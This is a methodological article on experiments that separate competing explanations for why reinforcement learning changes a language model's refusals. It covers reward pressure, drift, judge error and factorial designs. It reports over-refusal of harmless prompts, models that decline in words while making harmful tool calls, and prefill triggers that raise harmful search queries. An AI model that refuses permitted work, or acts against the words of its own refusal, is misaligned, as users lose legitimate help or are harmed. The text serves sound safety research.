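# Experiments for finding out why reinforcement learning changed a language model's refusals

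## What refusal is, how reinforcement learning can change it, and the competing explanations

A language model refuses when it declines a request, usually because carrying it out would help someone do harm. Developers deliberately train chat models to do this. They then often train the same models further with reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens responses that earn a reward, to make them better at mathematics, programming or using tools. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) found no loss of safety after RL on mathematics and code. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) found that models kept their refusals after RL on search tasks, but sent far more harmful queries to the search engine once a short prompt or prefilled text led them to search first.

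At least seven explanations could account for results like these, and most of them predict the same numbers before and after RL. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a model learns to refuse and what a single step of RL does to it.

### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest way to teach a model to refuse is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given responses. Developers pair harmful prompts with written refusals, and training makes those refusals more probable. RL can also teach refusal. In *AlphaAlign* (2025), every training prompt is labeled harmful or harmless. A small program checks whether the model's final answer is a refusal, and the reward depends on whether the answer fits the label.

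Either way, the behaviour spreads beyond the prompts in the training set. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measures how much a training step on one prompt changes the model's output on another. It finds a strong effect among harmful prompts, which is why a modest set of examples can produce broad refusal. The effect is also strong between harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful, so the model starts to refuse those too. This over-refusal can be severe. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), one model refused 67% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark after RL with a safety reward and generic harmless data. Training that weakens refusal on some prompts can presumably weaken it on similar prompts too.

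The refusal rate is the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that a model declines, according to a stated judge (a keyword rule, a person or, most often now, another language model). The refusal change is the refusal rate after RL minus the starting model's rate, measured on the same prompts with the same judge.

The concern that later training could weaken a model's safety training predates the current wave of RL. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets could do this unintentionally, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. However, they studied fine-tuning on given responses, and RL differs from that in ways that could matter a good deal.

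### What RL maximises

Outcome-rewarded RL lets the model make its own attempts at a task and reinforces them according to whether the task succeeded at the end. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the objective in its usual form:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt from the training set and y is a response that the model samples for it. θ stands for the model's weights, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with those weights assigns to y given x. (RL researchers call such a model a policy.) The reward r(x, y) is, in the simplest case, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over prompts and sampled responses. π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen model, usually the one training started from. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses sampled from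 π_θ. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The coefficient β, zero or larger, sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. Training programs estimate the divergence from sampled tokens, and the choice of estimator matters.

Drift is the change in the model's output distribution, relative to the reference policy, on a given set of prompts. The KL penalty averages drift over the training prompts, so if those are all algebra problems, it does not measure drift on requests for malware.

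The objective has a known optimum, which Chen and colleagues also give:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. It cancels when the formula for a compliant answer is divided by the formula for a refusal, so the odds of complying are the starting odds multiplied by exp((r_comply − r_refuse) / β). If both answers get the same reward, the odds don't change. If complying gets 1, refusing gets 0, and β is 0.05 (the value Chen and colleagues used), the multiplier is e^20, or about 485 million. A model that started out complying with that prompt once in a million tries would end up refusing it about once in 500.

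Real runs stop well short of this optimum, so the number shows the direction of the pressure but is a poor guide to its size in practice. The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for every prompt. Any effect of algebra training on refusals of malware requests has to come through these shared weights.

### One GRPO update

Many of these runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *OR Else* (2026) traces to the DeepSeekMath project. GRPO scores each attempt against other attempts at the same prompt. One update works as follows.

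1. The training program takes a prompt x and samples G responses, y_1 to y_G, from the model as it stands. It keeps a record of those weights as the old policy, π_old.
2. A reward function scores the responses, giving r_1 to r_G.
3. The program turns each score into an advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + δ), where mean and std are the average and standard deviation within the group and δ is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero.
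4. Every token of response y_i receives the same advantage A_i. *ReMaRL* (2026) states this rule for all the actions in an attempt.
5. For each token the program computes the ratio ρ between its probability under the current weights and under π_old. It then adjusts the weights to increase the smaller of ρ·A_i and clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_i, averaged over tokens, less the KL penalty. The clip function holds the ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability much further in one round.

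The old policy and the reference policy are easy to confuse. The program replaces the old policy every round, but the reference policy normally stays frozen for the whole run.

Suppose a coding dataset contains a request for a port scanner, a tool that both network administrators and intruders use. The model refuses four times out of five and writes working code once, so the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4 (dividing by five, though conventions differ). The working code gets an advantage of +2 and each refusal gets −0.5. The update makes the code more likely and the refusals less likely, even though the reward function contains no rule about refusals.

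If all five attempts decline, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward gradient. A firm refusal habit can therefore persist under GRPO, because the algorithm has no compliant answer to reinforce until one is sampled. On an algebra problem that no attempt refuses, the advantages reflect the quality of the algebra and carry no information about refusal.

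### Seven explanations for a change in refusal

The port scanner is a case of direct reward pressure, where refusal changes because complying gets a higher reward than refusing on prompts the model trains on. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) document similar pressure in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 language models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using a simulated user's satisfaction with the response as the reward. Half of the simulated users wanted agreeable responses that were harmful or slanted, such as encouragement to take up smoking to stay thin. In a regression of the reward on features of the responses, plain refusals ("I cannot") lowered the reward in all three environments. The regression covers only responses that the models happened to produce, and the study scored harmful encouragement and political flattery instead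 of refusal rates. It is therefore good evidence that a reward can discourage refusal without anyone writing that rule down, but weaker evidence about how much less a model refuses as a result.

Direct pressure to refuse less can also come from harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models on helpful answers to harmless requests that they had tended to refuse, and the models then complied with harmful requests more often. This happened only when the gap between the model's initial refusal and the supplied answer was large enough and the model could not close it by relying on a narrow surface cue. The experiment trained on supplied answers rather than with RL, but RL on many harmless questions about security or medicine could plausibly have the same effect.

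Incidental drift is the explanation for runs in which refusal was never rewarded or punished. The model learns algebra, for example, and its outputs shift in general, including its refusals. The best-known support is *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which found that KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot of what it could do before. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the fit as R² = 0.96, across several kinds of RL and SFT. If refusal behaves like other things a model can forget, runs with more drift should lose more of it. This prediction depends heavily on that assumption, and Chen and colleagues report that the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

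Refusals may also change because of where the training responses come from. On-policy data are responses sampled from the current model, while off-policy data come from an earlier version or another model. GRPO is already slightly off-policy. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that the attempts come from the old policy and that the ratio ρ reweights them to approximate fresh ones. Training becomes more off-policy when separate machines generate attempts with weights many updates out of date, or when engineers mix in solutions from a stronger model. Such data can contain responses that the model itself would almost never sample, so a firm refusal habit no longer protects it. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, imitating a larger model's answers lowered its performance on other tasks by an average of 38.5 percentage points, while GRPO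 caused no measurable drop. Two of those other tasks were safety tests, but the average also includes mathematics and instruction following, so it doesn't measure the change in refusals.

RL may also change refusals by changing the form of the reply. A refusal usually comes in the opening words, and RL for reasoning or search teaches the model to open with something else, such as a passage of reasoning or a tagged search call. Yang and colleagues' study gave a reward of 0.2 for a wrong answer in valid tags and 0 for a reply with neither an answer nor valid tags, so a plain refusal would earn 0. A different chat template (the fixed text that separates the user's turn from the model's) can have a similar effect if RL training doesn't use the one under which the model learned to refuse. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) cites several studies in which agents carried out harmful requests that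 the same models refused as chatbots. The weights were identical, so context alone can lower refusal. If this explanation is right, a model might still refuse after RL when it is given its old template.

Interference in shared parameters would mean that the weights RL adjusts for the task also carry refusal. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places refusal in the network's middle blocks and in its MLP layers, the parts of each block that process tokens one at a time. Task training almost inevitably changes these parts too. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on grade-school arithmetic substantially lowered the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a method designed to preserve the internal structure of refusal kept much more of that safety. However, refusal may not have a single, well-defined mechanism. Earlier work had found one direction in a model's internal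 activations whose removal suppressed refusal. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tried this on five models, and removing the direction they had extracted made refusals more frequent in two of them (Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 27B).

Refusal may have declined because nothing in training maintained it, even if nothing pushed against it. Developers who want agents to stay safe often include safety examples in the training mix. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes several such schemes, among them AgentAlign, which combines refusals of harmful agent requests with harmless multi-step tool tasks. A run on mathematics alone has no such examples, so no update pushes refusal back up after it slips. Adding refusal examples would probably restore the refusal rate whatever had lowered it, so a recovery would show that safety data are a remedy but would not identify the cause.

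Finally, a flawed evaluation may give a misleading picture of how refusal changed. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares language models with research agents built on top of them. With plain harmful prompts, GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of the time and gave a successful harmful answer 2.7% of the time. For DrugAgent, built on the same model, the figures were 8.7% and 1.3%. Anyone who tracked only the refusal rate would have concluded that DrugAgent was much less safe, even though it gave successful harmful answers less often.

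A judge can also make the opposite error and miss harmful content. In Tian and colleagues' *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a coding model fine-tuned on harmful data had an initial refusal probability between 0.6 and 0.9 on 68 requests, but went on to produce harmful content on 52 of them. A judge that reads only the first sentence would miss most of those cases. Model judges also make subtler mistakes. Yang and colleagues noticed that theirs often mislabeled a repeated search as a refusal.

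### Why several explanations can be true at once

These explanations describe different parts of the problem. Reward pressure and missing safety data are about what training encouraged, drift is about the model's outputs, interference is about its weights, and an evaluation artefact is about the measurement. The term "drift" is especially confusing because it refers only to a measured distance, and "incidental drift" adds a claim about what caused that distance.

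In the port scanner example, the reward punishes refusals on security prompts. Training therefore moves the model's outputs on those prompts away from the reference policy, and it does so by changing weights that also support refusal of plainly harmful requests. Reward pressure, drift and interference are then all correct descriptions of one causal chain. If a stronger KL penalty prevented the loss of refusals, that would show that drift was a step between training and the loss. It would not rule out the reward as a cause, because the reward may have acted through drift. In such a case, an experimenter can learn more by testing what happens to refusal when the reward stops favouring compliance and everything else stays the same than by arguing over whether drift or reward was responsible.

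### Refusing in chat and holding back in tool calls

The discussion so far has covered only written refusals. A model with tools can also act, and its actions can contradict what it writes, even without any RL in between. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) recorded cases in which a model's text declined a harmful request while its tool calls carried out the forbidden action. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found the same mismatch in open-weight models, which issued the search and then declined in words.

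Gupta and colleagues measured how often this happens by writing matched versions of the same request for plain chat and for a setting with tools such as wire transfers, patient records and student grades. They used fixed rules to flag forbidden calls. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe call under ordinary tool prompts. The 10% figure makes Command R 7B look safer than it was, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The versions with tools also named specific tools in the prompt, so the gap between the two settings reflects a change of wording as well as the presence of tools.

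Training a model to refuse harmful requests in writing does not reliably stop it from making harmful tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* reports fine-tuning several models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals, plus 80 harmless examples. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the models also held back from harmful tool calls and kept the harmless behaviour that was tested. In other combinations, Qwen2.5-7B produced strings of repeated tool-call tokens, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling tools on harmless requests. The experiment used a single random seed, so it is only a pilot, but it is enough to show that the refusal rate should not be used as a stand-in for safe action.

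*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal is all-or-nothing, whereas a safe action needs a limit on its scope. Suppose someone asks an agent to clear one folder and it deletes the whole disk. Refusal rates can't measure this failure, because refusing the request would also have been wrong.

This bears on the disagreement between the two RL studies. Cho and colleagues scored the harmfulness of written answers to harmful prompts, and Yang and colleagues also scored each search query. The findings are compatible, because a model's behaviour in chat can stay stable while the safety of its searches falls sharply.

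## Choosing comparisons that separate the explanations

An experiment can separate two explanations only if it includes a comparison for which they predict different results. The overall change in refusals is rarely enough, because it combines the effects of everything that differed between the two measurements, including the prompts, the reward, the template and several hundred updates on the model's own output.

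In *VeriLogic* (2026), GRPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on logic problems from 90.00% to 92.70%, but a matched run with random rewards reached 91.94%. About 1.9 of the 2.7 points therefore came without any information about which answers were right. A fall in refusals could also have little to do with what the reward favoured.

It is better to compare two trained arms that differ in only one respect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models with GRPO under two sets of automated tests, one of which accepted many broken programs that the other caught. Both arms used the same tasks, seeds, settings and amount of computation, so any difference larger than the noise between seeds must come from the tests. Comparisons between named methods seldom isolate one difference in this way. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas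 and colleagues (2020) found that most of the advantage of PPO, a popular RL algorithm, over TRPO, another one, came from details that appeared only in the code or as side notes to the algorithm. Cho and colleagues' comparison of RL with SFT has a similar weakness, because other groups had trained the supervised models on different data.

### A prediction for each explanation

Each row of this table pairs an explanation with a change that should remove its effect. The last column gives a rival explanation that predicts the same result.

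| Explanation | Intervention | Predicted result | Rival that predicts the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward pressure | Remove the training prompts on which refusing costs reward, or pay refusals as much as compliance | Refusal stays near its starting rate | Incidental drift, because the model now has less reason to move |
| Incidental drift | Raise β in a run without task-refusal conflict | Refusal loss shrinks along with drift on harmful prompts | Interference, because the weights probably move less too |
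| Off-policy data | Sample every response from the current model, with the same prompts and reward | Refusal loss shrinks or disappears | Incidental drift, if on-policy training stays closer to the starting model |
| Changed form of reply | Test the trained model with its old template, or with reasoning switched off | Refusal returns although the weights are the same | Flawed evaluation, if the judge misreads the new format |
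| Interference in shared parameters | Freeze the weights that seem to carry refusal | Refusal survives while task reward still rises | Incidental drift, because fewer weights can change |
| Nothing maintained refusal | Add refusal examples to the training mix | Refusal survives | Almost any other, because the examples counteract most causes |
| Flawed evaluation | Rescore the same saved responses with a second judge and by hand | The apparent change disappears | Changed form of reply, if refusals now come later in the text than the first judge looks |

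The last column can also help the experimenter choose which arm to add next. If freezing some layers preserves refusal, for example, the experimenter can train an unfrozen arm with β high enough to limit drift to the same amount. If that arm also keeps its refusals, the location of the frozen weights probably didn't matter.

Without such an arm, even detailed evidence can fit two explanations at once. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports on models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples. The largest model kept its safety and, unlike the other two, almost never entered its thinking mode, which fits a change in the form of the reply. But the results also fit interference. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the refuse-or-comply decision from internal activations, kept working in the largest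 model, while in the two smaller ones it no longer did better than always guessing the most common answer. Switching off thinking in the 7-billion-parameter model would be more informative than comparing it with a larger one.

The experiment in the freezing row can also go wrong if the list of layers comes from earlier work, because the layers that carry refusal in one model may be the wrong ones to freeze in another. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught three models to refuse using three training methods, and found that the method changed how the models computed refusal internally.

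### Why changing one factor at a time misses interactions

The following refusal rates are invented. Four arms start from the same model and train for the same number of steps. Two arms have task-refusal conflict in their training prompts, and the other two don't. Within each pair, one arm has a KL penalty.

| | β = 0.05 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 91% | 87% |
| Conflict | 80% | 55% |

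Conflict lowers refusal by 11 points with the penalty (91 − 80) and by 32 points without it (87 − 55). The difference between these two effects, 21 points, is the interaction. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, writes the interaction between two factors as M11 − M10 − M01 + M00, where M is the result and each digit records whether a factor is on. If conflict and the absence of the penalty each count as "on", the formula gives 55 − 80 − 87 + 91 = −21. The minus sign means that the two together lower refusal by 21 points more than the sum of their separate effects.

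An experimenter who changes one factor at a time sees only three of the four arms. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes two common patterns. An add-one-in study starts from the baseline and adds components. From the 91% arm, adding the conflict alone lowers the rate by 11 points and removing the penalty alone lowers it by 4, which suggests a combined drop of 15 points, but the actual drop is 36. A leave-one-out study starts from the full combination and removes one component at a time. From the 55% arm, removing the conflict raises the rate by 32 points and restoring the penalty raises it by 25. These add up to 57 points, more than the whole drop.

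Real ablations overcount in this way too. *UniSD* (2026) tested a training recipe with five components, which scored 85.0% on a science test. Removing one component lowered accuracy to 81.5%, the same as the untrained model, so that component seems to account for the entire gain. Removing any of the others also lowered accuracy, so the separate drops add up to more than the gain.

There is a theoretical reason to expect conflict and β to interact. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a given prompt, the change in safety at the optimum is at most

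|Cov(s, exp(g/β))| / E[exp(g/β)]

where s is the probability that a response is safe, g is the probability that it succeeds at the task, and the covariance and average are over the starting model's responses. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and β makes no difference. If unsafe responses succeed more often, a smaller β exaggerates their advantage, because β divides the reward inside the exponential. The theorem leaves out spillover through shared weights, which would account for the 4-point loss in the invented arms without conflict.

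A second factor can also reveal an effect that would otherwise be missed, as the search trigger did in Yang and colleagues' study. Without the trigger, Qwen's refusal score was 91.8% before RL and 92.5% after, so RL would have looked harmless.

If every arm is equally noisy, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of an effect averaged over both settings of the other factor, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes about four times as many runs. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* treats studying two treatments with the sample size needed for one and testing whether they interact as generally incompatible aims, partly because they need different sample sizes. Whether a result counts as an interaction also depends on the scale. With no interaction, the worst arm in the invented example would have refused 76% of the time if effects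 add up in percentage points, and about 73% if they multiply the odds of refusing. A result of 55% is an interaction on either scale, but a result of 73% would be one only in percentage points.

### Dividing the loss between two causes

The Shapley value, a rule from economics for dividing a joint result, is one way to decide how much of the 36-point fall is due to conflict. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) defines it as a factor's average contribution over every order in which the factors could change. If conflict comes first, it accounts for 11 points and removing the penalty accounts for the other 25. If removing the penalty comes first, it accounts for 4 points and conflict accounts for the other 32. The average for conflict is (11 + 32) / 2 = 21.5 points, and the average for removing the penalty is (25 + 4) / 2 = 14.5.

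The method's main advantage is that the shares add up to the total. With two factors, the Shapley value also equals the ordinary main effect, which for the conflict is 21.5 points, the difference between the top row's average (89%) and the bottom row's (67.5%). Removing the conflict would recover 11 points for a developer with a penalty in place and 32 for one without, so 21.5 doesn't predict what either would gain. The 21-point interaction comes from both factors together. The rule gives half to each because it treats all orders alike, and no measurement could show that this division is the right one.

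The shares also depend on what the experimenter varies. Comparing β = 0 with β = 0.2 would probably produce a different split. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), which uses Shapley values to explain changes in a model's performance, proves that a factor that stays the same gets a share of zero. All four invented arms use the same RL algorithm, so the algorithm's share is zero, even if another algorithm would have preserved every refusal. An experimenter should therefore publish all the arms and treat the split as an optional summary.

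### Matching at equal steps, equal reward or equal drift

Arms that train for the same number of steps can end up with different task rewards and different amounts of drift. Choosing checkpoints that match on one of these, as an experimenter might do to make the comparison fairer, changes the question being tested and can reverse the answer.

Of the two invented arms with conflict, the one with the penalty refuses 80% of the time after 400 steps and the one without it refuses 55%. Suppose that the arm without the penalty learned faster, so that it reached the other arm's final task reward at step 100, when it still refused 84% of the time, and that by step 140 it had drifted as far on harmful prompts as the other arm had by step 400 and refused 76% of the time. The refusal rate with the penalty is then 25 points higher at equal steps, 4 points lower at equal reward and 4 points higher at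 equal drift.

A team with a fixed training schedule needs to compare arms at equal steps. Comparing at equal reward suits a team that will stop training once the model is good enough at the task. Comparing at equal drift tests whether distance from the reference policy is enough to explain the loss of refusals. If two arms have drifted equally far and one refuses much less, distance alone doesn't explain the loss. Arms with equal drift can still differ in reward. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), GRPO and PPO gained less reward for a given KL divergence than theory allows, while sampling several answers and keeping the best came close to the limit.

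Reward and drift are both outcomes of the treatment, and matching on an outcome can bias a comparison even when the original experiment was sound. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) give an example from political science in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. They told a random group of participants that Donald Trump had named a Colorado judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. The message lowered support for keeping the judge by 0.214 on a four-point scale. But when they split participants by how close they felt to the judge's politics, measured after the message, the apparent effect was +0.257 among those who felt close and −0.460 among the rest. Because the message had made the judge seem more conservative, the people who felt close to her after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close without reading it, so the two groups were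 no longer comparable.

The same thing happens if an experimenter compares only the runs that reached a target reward. With a strong penalty, perhaps two seeds in five reach it, and they may be the ones that moved furthest from the reference policy. Mediation analysis, which tries to estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, has the same problem. A regression that controls for drift measures the remaining effect of conflict only if nothing else, such as longer responses, influences both drift and refusal. Setting β directly is safer, although β can affect more than drift.

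Zhang found a similar problem in the scoring of responses. In the arm with the weaker tests, about 82% of the programs that passed those tests also passed the extra ones, which made that arm's results look good. But only 50.0% of all attempts in that arm passed both sets, slightly below the 50.4% of programs that passed the extra tests in the other arm.

Four rules prevent most of these mistakes.

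1. Report the result at equal steps first, with every seed included.
2. Choose any target reward or drift before training, and report how many runs never reached it.
3. Measure drift on harmful prompts as well as on the training prompts, with the same estimator in every arm.
4. Calculate the refusal rate over all responses, not only those that are well formed or contain a search, because training may have changed which responses qualify.

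### Staging the arms on a small budget

Testing every combination of factors usually takes too much compute. In *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a study of RL for agents, a typical training job took about six hours on eight A100 processors, or 48 GPU-hours. At that rate, with three seeds per arm, the 2×2 design would take 576 GPU-hours, and crossing seven yes-or-no factors would take more than 18,000. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports using about 32,000 GPU-hours, on newer H100 processors, for a grid of 324 runs.

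Statisticians sometimes save money by running only a chosen fraction of the combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four factors with 8 arms instead of 16, chosen so that each factor's main effect stays separate from interactions between pairs. But such a design can't distinguish some pairs' interactions from others. For example, an interaction between conflict and β might look identical to one between freezing and data source. When interactions are the point of the experiment, it makes more sense to run every combination in a small design and then add to it.

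A reasonable order is as follows.

1. **Checks that need no training.** Rescore the saved responses with a second judge and run the trained model with its old template. Then sample the starting model several times on each training prompt and count the prompts that produce both refusals and rewarded compliance. Those are the prompts on which GRPO can push against refusal from the start. Zhang used a similar audit, with 16 samples per task from the untrained model, to find where the weak tests accepted broken programs. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with where false rewards later appeared, though they did not predict how much damage training would do.
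2. **Two arms.** Repeat the original run, and train a copy with the conflict removed and everything else the same. Use the β of the run under investigation, since that is the run that needs explaining.
3. **The other two arms.** Change β in both conditions to complete the 2×2 design. This is worth doing even if conflict made little difference in the first pair, because a strong penalty may have hidden its effect.
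4. **One further factor.** Add random rewards, fully on-policy data or freezing, depending on which explanations remain. *CONCORD-Rec* saved runs in this way by adding its fourth factor only to the best and most informative arms of a completed three-factor design.

Short pilot runs can further reduce the compute needed. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes testing design choices for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, training the stable ones for longer, and using 16,000-GPU-hour runs only for a final leave-one-out study. Some choices became unstable when trained for longer than the first tests, so a pilot in which refusal doesn't change is weak evidence about a full run. Saving the optimizer state along with the weights lets the experimenter resume a pilot instead of starting again.

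### Writing down predictions first

With seven explanations available, an experimenter who has already seen the results can make at least one fit almost any pattern. Before each stage, the experimenter should record what each remaining explanation predicts, how large a difference would count, and which arm to run next in each case. For the first pair of arms, the note might read: "If removing the conflict raises refusal by at least 8 points, we keep direct reward pressure as a possible explanation. If the confidence interval lies entirely below 3 points, we drop it at this β. Otherwise, we run more seeds."

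Zhang, for example, set the largest acceptable loss from training on the weaker tests at 1.5 percentage points before any pilot data existed. The measured loss was 0.20 points, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75, so even the upper bound was below the preset limit. Zhang also wrote three alternative sentences in advance for reporting how much of the falsely rewarded code was really wrong, and the data determined which one the paper could use. The paper labels every later analysis as exploratory.

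Before the main runs, Zhang checked by hand whether the labels for broken programs were reliable, but voided the check after finding that 8 of 24 verdicts depended on quirks of the tests. A replacement check also failed, with 6 of 20 labels overturned. Zhang published both failures and adopted a rule that any future check must have at least an 80% chance of passing when the instrument works. A refusal study should apply the same rule to its judge, because a check that a good judge would often fail gives the experimenter very little information.

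## Measuring refusal precisely enough to see a change

Suppose that in the first two arms, the model trained without task-refusal conflict refuses 270 of 300 harmful prompts (90%), and the model trained with it refuses 255 (85%). The conflict may have caused the 5-point gap, but so could the choice of prompts, chance in sampling the answers, mistakes by the judge, the prompt template, or the random seeds of the two training runs. Adding prompts or samples reduces some of this noise with little extra compute, but reducing the noise from training seeds requires training more models.

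### The choice of prompts

If a model refuses a share p of n prompts drawn at random from a larger population, the standard error of p is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 300 prompts and a 90% refusal rate, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.4 points either side.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to correct for groups of related questions, and finds that on one reading test the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. Refusal benchmarks can have such groups too, as in SORRY-Bench, which has ten prompts in each of 44 risk categories. If refusals within a category had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, and the standard error for 300 such prompts would rise from 1.7 to 2.9 points. This correction matters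 if the experimenter wants to generalize to categories outside the benchmark.

Adding more prompts of the same kind won't help if the benchmark has the wrong mix. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics and tested it on several sets of harmful prompts. The fine-tuned model was less harmful than the starting model on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that models complied with 46% of requests involving copyrighted material, a far higher rate than in any other category. A benchmark with many such requests would have a lower refusal rate, and changes in that rate might have little to do with dangerous requests.

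### Chance in the answers

Language models usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. Larsen gave four models 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, at four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one verdict. Even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token, the verdict changed between runs for 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen attributes this to processor rounding differences and noise in the judge.

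Sampling each prompt several times reduces this noise. If x is a prompt's true probability of refusal and the model answers each prompt K times, then

Var(p) = (Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]/K) / n

Suppose a model always refuses 85% of the prompts, never refuses 5%, and refuses the other 10% half of the time. Its refusal rate is 90%, Var(x) is 0.065 and E[x(1 − x)] is 0.025. Sampling five answers per prompt instead of one lowers the standard error only from 1.7 to 1.5 points, because most of the variance comes from the choice of prompts. That variance largely cancels when two models answer the same prompts. If their true probabilities were identical, the standard error of the difference between them would fall from 1.3 points to 0.6. Repeated sampling is therefore much more useful for comparing two models than for measuring one.

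Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour being measured. At temperature 0, the model may always refuse both a prompt that it would normally refuse 95% of the time and one that it would normally refuse 60% of the time. If RL lowered a prompt's refusal rate from 95% to 60%, the test could miss the change.

Chance can also create a fall in refusals when the experimenter keeps only prompts that the starting model refused. In the example above, selecting on a single trial would keep 90% of the prompts, including half of the uncertain ones. If the same model answered the selected prompts again, it would refuse only 97% of them, a 3-point fall without any training. The experimenter can avoid this problem by sampling the starting model again on the selected prompts and using the new refusal rate as the baseline.

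### Errors by the judge

Let π be the true refusal rate and q the share of responses that the judge labels as refusals. If the judge misses a fraction m of real refusals and mislabels a fraction f of compliant answers as refusals, then

q = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f

With m = 5% and f = 15%, a true rate of 90% appears as 87%, and a true rate of 80% appears as 79%. The judge has shrunk a 10-point change to 8 points, because it multiplies every true difference by 1 − m − f, which is 0.8 here. Solving for π gives the correction:

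π = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

This restores both true rates. It also increases the standard error by a quarter, even if the experimenter knows m and f exactly.

Using the same judge before and after RL can show a false change in the refusal rate if the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Suppose the true rate stays at 90%, but after RL the refusals come after a long passage of reasoning, and the judge misses 15% of them. The measured rate falls from 87% to 78%. Correcting both measurements with the judge's pre-RL error rates widens the false gap, giving 90% before RL and 79% after.

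Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a real case of this. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers, and it began to give similar, mostly incoherent answers to harmful prompts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled many of these answers unsafe. The measured harmfulness rate was 27.0% before fine-tuning and 48.7% for the most accurate fine-tuned version.

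The experimenter therefore needs to check the judge on responses from every arm. One practical method is for a person to label random samples of the responses that the judge called refusals and of those it called compliant, without knowing which arm they came from. If a is the share of real refusals in the first group and b the share in the second, the corrected rate is

π = q·a + (1 − q)·b

In the example with no real change, q is 78%, a is 98% and b is 61%, which gives the true rate of 90%. With 100 labels from each group, the uncertainty in a and b adds a standard error of about 1.5 points. A team looking for a 3-point difference would need more labels.

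Published agreement figures can make judges look better than they are. In Larsen's comparison, two model judges agreed on 89.1% of responses, but their Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.62. These figures imply that judges assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 71% of the time, mainly because most responses were refusals. The judges also differed on Llama 3.1 8B, with one finding inconsistent verdicts on 32% of its prompts and the other on 27%.

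*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the judge supplied with SORRY-Bench did better, with a κ of 0.81 against human labels in its original tests. But those tests don't measure how well it labels a model's responses after RL has changed their style.

### The template and the software

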